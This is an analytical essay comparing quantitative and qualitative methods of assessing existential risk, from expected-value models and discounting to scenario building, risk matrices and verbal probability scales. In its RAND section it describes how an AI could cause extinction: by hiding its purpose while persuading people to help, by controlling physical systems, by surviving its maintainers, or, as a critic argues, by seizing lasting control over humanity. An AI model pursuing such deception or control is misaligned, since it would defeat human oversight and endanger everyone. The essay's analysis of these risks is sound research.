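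In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe by breaking the argument for it into six premises, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplying them. He argued that numbers avoid the vagueness of words such as "plausible", and that a figure for each premise lets readers find the step they reject and substitute their own estimate. He presented the figures as rough and subjective, and acknowledged that splitting a claim into many steps can make the total misleadingly low. The total is also sensitive to the probability given to each premise. For example, lowering all six from 80 to 60 per cent reduces it from 26 to 5 per cent.

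Carlsmith's reasons support writing down probability estimates, but they do not show that a legislature should use them in expected-value calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on that point. A government choosing between the tournament's estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent would be choosing between two groups with nearly the same record of accuracy. But their objection applies equally to low estimates, so a government that considers the 3 per cent estimate too unreliable to justify restricting AI cannot use the 0.38 per cent estimate to justify leaving it alone.

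## Calculating the expected value of reducing a risk

A probability does not by itself show how much anyone should spend on preventing a catastrophe. The assessor must also decide how much the catastrophe would destroy, and how far a proposed measure would lower its probability:

expected benefit = reduction in probability × loss

Assessors who count only people now alive put the loss from human extinction at about eight billion lives. Others include everyone who might live later, and some of their estimates have 27 zeros.

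### Expected deaths

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could set off a reaction consuming the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered with theoretical arguments and upper limits on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, so the survival of the Moon and the stars shows that such collisions can't be very dangerous. One group concluded that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

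In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limit of one in 50 million on the chance that a collider would kill everyone by a world population of six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most conservative limit, about one in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that the authorities would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, as he assumed, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

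These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent set aside the theoretical arguments and asked only whether the astronomical limits were reassuring enough. A limit on the risk is of little use unless it takes account of how many people the accident would kill. Multiplying the limit by the world's population is the simplest way to do that, although the leader of the panel at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning a similar experiment, thought it "absurd".

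Kent then calculated an acceptable limit. British policy on nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a thousand trillion. Kent also counted the people who would never be born, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Ten billion people at a time, each living a century, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable.

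It is hard to see how anyone could show that an experiment meets such limits, since even a small chance of a flaw in the safety argument could add more risk than they allow. Kent also concedes that he left out the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. He is less sympathetic to the "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. The fact that far more people die of natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

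### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they regulate roads and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider a ten-year American programme of vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

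The calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the programme reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting this sum at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

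The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation ignores foreigners and smaller disasters. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes the programme worth $517 billion to them alone. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

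The weakest input is the reduction in risk. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, but Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 only by saying that it seems plausible. They combine Ord's estimates for the three dangers into a risk of 17 per cent a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade, so a reduction of 0.1 points would mean removing about a nineteenth of the decade's risk. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction by 2100 (1 per cent) and for the death of a tenth of humanity (9 per cent) imply a lower risk of five billion deaths, between 0.13 and 1.2 per cent a decade. At the lower end, the same reduction would mean removing about three-quarters of the risk.

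The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly probability of another from 1 to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's proposed measures against pandemics would cost.

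An analyst can also calculate how much a life must be worth to justify a project. UVA Darden's *evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, an account of research at the University of Virginia's business school, does this for two telescopes. Adding the NEO Surveyor, a space telescope proposed for deployment in 2027, makes sense if a life is worth more than $3 million. A government that values a life at $7 million when it regulates cars would need a reason to use less than half that value for asteroids.

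### Adding future lives

Bostrom argued in 2013 that extinction would prevent more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even if people would never have settled other planets or existed as software. A population of one billion, with each person living a century, would add up to that many lives over a billion years. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected value of 10⁸ lives, a hundred times that of a programme that saved a million people.

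*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) used the same reasoning to estimate the cost-effectiveness of a plan to detect and deflect dangerous asteroids. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) updated this work and applied it to the asteroid surveys that astronomers have carried out since the 1990s for about $600 million. The cost per life saved is the cost of the surveys divided by P × D × A, where P is the probability of an impact, D is the expected number of deaths, and A is the chance that early detection averts them.

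| | Impact of 1 to 10 km | Impact over 10 km, humanity stays on Earth | Impact over 10 km, humanity settles the solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in a century (P) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Expected lives lost (D) | 1.9 billion | 10¹² | 10²⁵ |
| Chance of averting the loss (A) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Cost per life saved | $31,600 | $18,000 | Far below one cent |

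The two larger losses are 1 per cent of the whole human future, because Newberry assumes that an asteroid over 10 kilometres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Future lives barely change the case for the surveys if humanity stays on Earth, but if it spreads through the solar system, each dollar spent on the surveys saves about 500 million lives. The result therefore depends on an assumption about where humanity will live, which astronomers could not measure.

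The chance of averting an impact is a placeholder, and Newberry does not use it consistently. Newberry puts the cost of searching for the remaining asteroids at about $75,000 per life saved, but this holds only if the search removes almost all the remaining risk. With the 1 in 20 chance used earlier, the cost rises to $1.5 million per life saved, still below the roughly $9 million that Newberry gives as the usual government value of a life.

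Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made the corresponding estimate for biological threats in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They supposed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of extinction this century by 1 per cent of its existing level, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ life-years. Since they had no agreed probability of extinction, they used three models. The last column below repeats their calculation without future generations. It uses the estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total.

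| Model | Expected extinctions per century | Cost per life-year, future people included | Cost per life-year, present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $5,100 to $200,000 |
| 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $1.3 million to $65 million |
| 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $730,000 to $2 million |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity. This holds for all three models, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10,000. But if future people are not counted, only Model 1 gives a cost that a health ministry might accept, assuming the spending has no benefit except preventing extinction. In practice, measures against the worst pandemics would also prevent many smaller ones.

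### How long the future lasts

Multiplying by 10¹⁶ life-years treats survival this century as if it guaranteed the rest of the future. But people who escape one catastrophe may die in the next. Toby Ord, Tom Adamczewski and the philosopher David Thorstad have each worked with a simple model that allows for this. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then

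E = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at one in six, this comes to only five centuries of value.

Now suppose that a programme reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving brings the value of this century, v, as well as the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r, so

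gain = fr × v/r = fv

Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries of value, whether that risk is one in six or one in a million. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future being protected by the same proportion. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century of value.

If the programme instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.06 centuries when the risk is one in six, and one century when it is one in 100. An assessor who thinks the risk is high and will always stay high therefore has less reason to fund the removal of each percentage point.

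This changes if the danger is temporary. Let the risk fall to q in every century after this one. The value of surviving this century is now v/q, and

gain = fr × v/q

With f = 0.1, r = 1/6 and q = 1/10,000, the gain is 0.1 × 1/6 × 10,000, or about 167 centuries. The programme has the same effect on this century's risk as before, but is worth 1,667 times as much. The increase comes from assuming the time of perils hypothesis, which is that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

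The fall must be steep and come soon. Throughout this table, the programme reduces a one-in-six risk by a tenth for one century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Gain, in centuries of value |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 1 in 6 | 0.1 |
| This century | 1 in 100 | 1.7 |
| This century | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| This century | 1 in 10,000 | 167 |
| Ten centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 32 |
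| Twenty centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 5.3 |
| Fifty centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety, so the gain from reducing the risk is nearly as small as if the danger never ended.

Ord estimates that all natural risks combined come to about one in 10,000 a century, so for total risk to fall that low, human-made dangers would have to disappear almost entirely. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and perhaps pandemics, but less against a hostile AI that could follow the settlers. Better institutions or safer technology might reduce the other dangers. But people developed nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens in the past century, and nobody can rule out new dangers. The hypothesis might be true, but a high estimate of present risk is not evidence for it.

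### Thorstad's criticisms and the replies

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known estimates have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. His first objection is that they confuse the risk in a single century with cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over the whole future. Bostrom's example is a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. Lowering cumulative risk by that much would require giving humanity at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For that, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. If the present risk per century is anywhere near one in six, this would be an extraordinary achievement.

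If Bostrom's reduction applies only to this century, Thorstad's second complaint is relevant. He objects that the estimates ignore background risk, which is the danger from other sources and from later centuries. If each century has a billion people, each living for the whole century, and the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect a future of six billion lives if it survives this century. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 60 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation.

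The same correction affects the biosecurity estimates. Ten billion people facing a constant one in six risk per century can expect 6 × 10¹² life-years if they survive this century, so each life-year costs about 1,667 times as much as in the published figures. The lowest estimate rises from $0.125 to about $210 per life-year, and the highest rises from $1,600 to about $2.7 million.

His third complaint is that large estimates assume humanity will fill the Earth, or the space beyond it, to capacity and remain at that number, although birth rates have fallen in most rich countries and populations may shrink. This complaint matters less than the other two unless the decline is extreme, because a population one-tenth as large reduces the value of the future only tenfold. The population could also grow instead if people settle other planets.

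The complaint about background risk does the most damage, but it depends on the risk remaining high. Someone who is unsure about the time of perils can average over the possibilities. A person who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects a constant one in six risk, values the example programme at

0.1 × 167 + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 17 centuries

Even a 1 per cent chance of permanent safety gives the programme an expected value of about 1.8 centuries, eighteen times its value under constant risk. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the constant-risk model that the programme is worth only 0.1 centuries. The reply gets weaker as the chance falls, because the result then depends on a tiny probability of enormous value, and nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of permanent safety from a 0.01 per cent chance.

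Another reply is that prevention can be a good use of money without having astronomical value. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán values each year of present human life at 0.85 quality-adjusted life-years for each of eight billion people, or 680 billion per century. If $400 billion reduced this century's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the risk was otherwise one in six in every century, the gain would be 0.006 centuries. That is about four billion quality-adjusted life-years, at a cost of roughly $100 each. American analysts often accept $50,000 or more per quality-adjusted life-year. Thorstad's corrections therefore undermine the claim that reducing existential risk outweighs every other cause, but leave a strong case for measures that achieve reductions of this size.

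### Which assumptions move the answer most

Muñoz Morán, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extended the survival model to years instead of centuries, to risks and values that change over time, and to programmes whose effects last for different periods. In one example, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2229 per cent for a century, which amounts to a one in five chance over that century, and 0.01 per cent afterwards. The example assumes that the world ends after 10,000 years in any case and that a programme halves the risk for five years.

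On these assumptions the programme is worth about 29 years of value at the present level. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Gain, in years of value |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| The effect lasts 1 year | 5.7 |
| The effect lasts 50 years | 290 |
| The effect lasts 500 years | 710 |
| Yearly risk in the first century is twice as high | 46 |
| Later risk is 0.1 per cent a year | 5.0 |
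| Later risk stays at 0.2229 per cent a year | 2.5 |
| The world lasts 100,000 years | 45 |

The length of the effect and the later risk matter most. Doubling the immediate risk, which forecasters argue about, raises the gain by only about 60 per cent, whereas extending the effect from five years to fifty raises it tenfold. Muñoz Morán contrasts a law restricting computing power for AI, which the next government might repeal after five years, with a shield in space that could protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. Assessors might do better to estimate how long a proposed remedy will last than to keep refining the probability of extinction.

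Growth in the value of the future can matter just as much. The earlier programme reduces a constant one in six risk by a tenth for one century. If each century is worth the same, the gain is 0.1 centuries. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the gain is 0.6. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 6.6, and with the cube it is about 109. Some researchers use cubic growth to represent settlement spreading through space in three dimensions. Rapid growth can therefore make prevention very valuable even without a time of perils.

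The assumptions also reinforce one another. Growth in proportion to time raises the gain sixfold under constant risk, but if the risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century, the same growth raises the gain from 167 centuries to about 1.7 million. Muñoz Morán suggests that growth probably has a limit, because humanity can reach only so much matter in an expanding universe. Nobody knows how high that limit is, so the model can show which assumptions matter but not which are true.

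### Whose values enter the calculation

Evidence about asteroids or viruses cannot settle whether future people should count. Some people hold that creating a person is never a benefit to anyone, however good that person's life would be. Beckstead, Singer and Wage point out that, on this view, the value of avoiding extinction is limited to its value for people who are alive today or will exist anyway. They consider the lost future the worst part of extinction. Kent agrees that future lives count equally, but he recognises that the majority may disagree and thinks policy on such risks should follow the majority.

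In 2003 Kent asked whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, and thought too few people had debated the question for anyone to know the general view. Shulman and Thornley report a later survey that asked something similar. At first, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Public opinion on this question is too unstable to supply a value for an expected-value calculation.

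The choice of discount rate can decide the result of an expected-value calculation without anyone noticing. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit in a century's time counts for about one-nineteenth of the same benefit today, and a constant annual benefit that continues for ever counts for only about as much as 33 years of it undiscounted. American agencies routinely use such rates, while the British guidelines on nuclear waste that Kent cites require equal protection for people living at any time in the future. An official who applied the American rates to extinction would give almost no weight to nearly all future generations.

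Shulman and Thornley accept that many people care about the distant future, but oppose basing government policy on the premise that losing it would be overwhelmingly bad. That premise would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters would reject a government that imposed such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley would instead count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would contribute for moral reasons. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could preserve civilisation.

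They expect this policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as unlimited concern for the future would, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending achieves much less. Suppose that a dangerous pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of escape reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If better monitoring has already halved the chance that an escape causes a catastrophe, the same research reduces the total risk by only a quarter of a point. This example makes diminishing returns plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly they set in.

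Their proposal gives the public more say than a philosopher's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives does, but it also involves value judgements. The main calculation counts only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and it measures moral concern in dollars, which gives more weight to wealthier people.

People who agree that future lives count may still disagree about whether those lives will be good. If the future contains more suffering than happiness, v is negative, and prolonging that future makes matters worse. Some people who care about the long term therefore prioritize preventing future suffering over making future generations more likely to exist.

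In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued that someone who concentrates only on preventing existential catastrophe may miss chances to make a surviving civilisation much better. They reject the assumption that almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as it could be. They also argue that the values and institutions that prevail this century may last for a very long time, and that people can influence which ones prevail.

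The survival model shows how large such an improvement would have to be. Reducing a one-in-six risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving this century from 83.3 to 85 per cent, which increases the expected value of the future by 2 per cent. Making every century of the future 2 per cent better would increase it by the same amount, whether or not the time of perils hypothesis is true. However, the improvement would have to last as long as humanity does, and people would first have to agree on what counts as better.

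## Assessing a risk without a probability

Qualitative assessors describe how a catastrophe could happen, what would have to fail first and who could intervene, but they don't assign it a numerical probability. Some also sort dangers into categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". This approach avoids false precision, but it has weaknesses, several of which psychologists have measured.

### Building a scenario

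An assessor first decides which outcome to explain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over the future. The assessor then works out a sequence of events that could lead to the chosen outcome, and asks at each step what might prevent the next.

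Sienicki and Sienicki divide a disaster that ends in extinction into steps. A dangerous process has real effects, the effects spread around the world, attempts to stop them fail, and the means of survival and recovery fail too. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that a computer failure could black out a continent would not show that everyone might die, because people live in very different places and some would adapt. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if institutions handed over one decision after another until people had no realistic way of taking them back. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of these outcomes.

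Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with knowledge that would help someone make them. The event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then draws a flowchart of the other conditions that connect the three. The same model could help medical researchers, so it leads to harm only if a malicious person gets to use it, which suggests checking customers' identities and protecting the model from theft.

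If nobody intends the harm, Chin instead recommends clearer accountability and investigations into the causes of earlier failures. Chin also asks whether the harm would come directly from the technology or from society's reaction to it, as when automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability.

### Searching for unlisted dangers

Horizon scanning is an organised search for new dangers, whereas a scenario starts from one that somebody has already thought of. In a common version adapted from the Delphi technique, each participant proposes several developments, and everyone anonymously scores the full list for novelty and importance. The group then discusses a shortlist and scores it again. It uses the scores to decide which developments deserve further study, not to estimate how probable they are.

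The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run a scan of this kind every year. Their first, for 2010, included microplastic pollution, which few people studied then and which is now a major field of research. But one success is weak evidence for the method, because a long enough list will usually contain something that turns out to matter. A fair test also has to count the issues that came to nothing and the important developments the participants missed.

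### Classifying dangers by how they do harm

Lists of existential risks usually name the source of the danger, such as an asteroid or a virus. Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, proposed sorting scenarios by three other features:

1. **The critical system that the scenario threatens.** This is something people need in order to survive, from the climate and the body's own cells to ecosystems, technology and institutions.
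2. **The way the harm spreads around the world.** It may travel through the atmosphere or through networks that people have built, or it may copy itself, as viruses and malicious software do.
3. **The failure to prevent or limit it.** Individuals, groups and institutions can all fail, and some failures occur because no institution has responsibility for the problem.

Beard and colleagues similarly describe global catastrophes as a combination of a triggering event, a collapse that spreads it and a failure to take adequate countermeasures. The table below applies the classification to four familiar scenarios.

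| Scenario | Critical system | Spread | Failure of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Food production, through loss of sunlight | Dust in the atmosphere | No government prepares a deflection mission |
| Nuclear war | Food production, through loss of sunlight | Soot in the atmosphere | Leaders misread a false alarm |
| Engineered pandemic | The human body | Contagion and air travel | A government conceals the first cases |
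| Attack on power grids | Electricity and everything that depends on it | Computer networks | Companies leave known flaws unrepaired |

Asteroid impacts and nuclear war have different causes and separate experts, but either could ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. Stored food or crops that grow in dim light would help in both cases. Someone who assesses each hazard separately might reject these preparations as too expensive both times, without noticing that a single programme would cover both hazards.

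The classification cannot show which row of the table deserves the most money. It also depends on the assessor's choices, since she could equally describe the pandemic as a threat to hospitals and food deliveries.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas divide risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure, as Cremer and Kemp do. They argue that humanity could suffer a catastrophe through weaknesses that seem too ordinary to count as existential risks.

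Solar storms show why the distinction between hazard, vulnerability and exposure matters. The great storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph lines. An equally strong storm today could damage the power grids on which hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries depend. The hazard has not changed, but people are more vulnerable to it, and more of what they need is exposed to it. Nobody can prevent a solar storm, but engineers can reduce vulnerability by protecting transformers, and a hospital can reduce its exposure to grid failure by having its own generators.

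This framework also covers slow decline better than a list of hazards does. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among researchers at the American research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux described AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". He feared that it would spread mistrust, weaken institutions and increase rivalry between states until people could no longer respond properly to a pandemic or climate change. No single event in this account would appear on a list of disasters. His colleague Jonathan Welburn also feared a collapse, in which a few owners of capital controlled the technology, the wealth and the decisions. But he expected the collapse to be temporary, even if the harm lasted for generations, so it might not be an existential catastrophe.

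The framework's weakness is its breadth, because almost any problem in a society makes it more vulnerable, including inequality, distrust and dependence on a few suppliers. An assessor can use a diagram of the interacting systems to trace how these problems reinforce one another, but she needs some idea of how much each contributes to the vulnerability before she can advise which to fix first.

### RAND's study of extinction by AI

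RAND published a full qualitative assessment, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team could disprove this with one convincing scenario but could not prove it by failing to find one, since they might have overlooked something.

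The team examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being, but not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation if it left survivors who could rebuild the population.

Vermeer's team thought that some people would probably survive even if the nine nuclear-armed countries launched all of their more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

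Vermeer's team judged pandemics more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's population would still leave over 800,000 people, and Vermeer considers a few thousand enough to revive the species. But the team thought that someone could probably design even deadlier pathogens. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that cut themselves off when they heard of the outbreak.

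The team thought that faster ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of these would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called releasing them on purpose "malicious geoengineering" (geoengineering is deliberate large-scale interference with the climate).

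The verdicts below come from the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, and from Vermeer's account.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Could AI bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The team found no plausible way past existing constraints |
| Pathogens | Possibly, if isolated communities also died | The team could not establish that this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out |
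| Malicious geoengineering | Yes | The team could not say how AI would be instrumental |

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team called it a true extinction threat, but had no clear account of what AI would add to it. They also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

The team then identified four things an AI would need on any of the three routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI that had all four, perhaps by accident.

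### Why RAND gave no probability

Vermeer writes that his team doubted the value of numerical forecasts for policy and risk reduction. He mentions forecasters who often put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. He later called such predictions "prophecies", in remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because each one depends on critical, untestable assumptions about how events will unfold.

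It is reasonable to refuse to publish a probability for this reason, but the study still relies on numbers. The team needed the number of warheads, the size of the human population and the smallest number of survivors from which it could recover. They used quantities where they had evidence for them, and did not try to quantify what an AI, or the people who build it, would do.

The nuclear finding rests on two separate arguments, and only one is likely to last. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, attributes the finding to the strict safeguards in nuclear command systems, which hold "at present". RAND's researchers accepted that this could change if governments brought AI into decisions about launching weapons, or if an AI gained access without permission. Vermeer's other argument, that the weapons could not kill everyone, would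 hold even if every safeguard failed, although billions of people could still die.

Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, makes a sharper objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that the decisive step is the loss of human control. An AI that already governed humanity could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It would also have no reason to hurry. If this is right, isolated communities are much less of an obstacle than RAND's researchers supposed, because the AI could take centuries to find them.

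The objection identifies a real gap, since the study concentrates on methods of killing rather than on how an AI might gain lasting control. But the objection starts from an AI that already has this control, and whether an AI could gain it is what most needs evidence. An AI with permanent power over humanity would also have caused an existential catastrophe, on most definitions, before it killed anyone. RAND's team made the question answerable by setting extinction as its standard, but that standard leaves this case out.

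Vermeer also rejects stopping AI development as a precaution, arguing that people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. His findings cannot support this conclusion by themselves, because whether the benefits justify the danger depends on how large the danger is, and his team declined to estimate it. His other recommendations are easier to defend without a probability, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and research on AI safety would also reduce other harms.

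### What people understand by "unlikely"

An assessor who avoids numbers still has to tell readers how seriously to take a danger. An editorial in the medical journal *The Lancet*, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, described the likelihood of nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as "low", which leaves readers to guess the probability. The editorial introduced the work of a commission that had found both threats carried "extinction potential" this century.

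People can agree on how to describe a risk in words while having very different probabilities in mind. In 1951 the office of the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

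Later experiments show that the errors follow a pattern. The psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, even when they could consult the official definitions. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest a higher probability when it describes extinction than when it describes a power cut.

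The phrase "cannot rule out" causes similar trouble. RAND's researchers used it about pathogens, and *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, uses a version of it. The Los Angeles Times columnist reported that RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction but "thought they probably should", while Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone. The phrase allows both readings because it is compatible with almost any probability.

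### The IPCC's scale

The IPCC tries to prevent such confusion by giving each word a fixed range. These are the main terms on its scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

IPCC scientists state their confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They judge confidence from the amount and quality of the evidence and from how far experts agree. An assessor could use the same system to call extinction by an asteroid this century exceptionally unlikely with high confidence, and extinction by AI very unlikely with low confidence. The low confidence would mean that new evidence could easily change the second judgement.

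The fixed ranges work best when readers can see them. In 2014, Budescu and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and printed the range beside each word for some participants. Those participants' interpretations were closer to the intended meanings than the other participants' were.

The scale's lowest category is also too wide for existential risk. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction by AI (0.38 per cent) and by nuclear war (0.074 per cent) both count as "exceptionally unlikely", and so does a risk of one in a billion. Climate scientists rarely need to distinguish between such risks, but someone choosing between dangers that could each kill everyone constantly does, and would have to add several categories below 1 per cent. She would then need evidence that could distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 100,000, which qualitative assessors say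 nobody has.

### When a risk matrix ranks dangers wrongly

Many companies and governments plot dangers on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or a colour, and officials deal with the highest ratings first. National risk registers often include such a matrix.

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose that "medium" likelihood means 1 to 10 per cent, "high" likelihood means anything above that, and "medium" severity means between one million and one billion deaths. The matrix rates a danger of medium severity as high if its likelihood is high, and as medium if its likelihood is medium. It would therefore rate a 20 per cent chance of two million deaths above a 5 per cent chance of 900 million, although the expected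 number of deaths is 400,000 in the first case and 45 million in the second.

| Danger | Probability | Deaths | Matrix rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 1.1 million | High | 121,000 |
| B | 9% | 900 million | Medium | 81 million |

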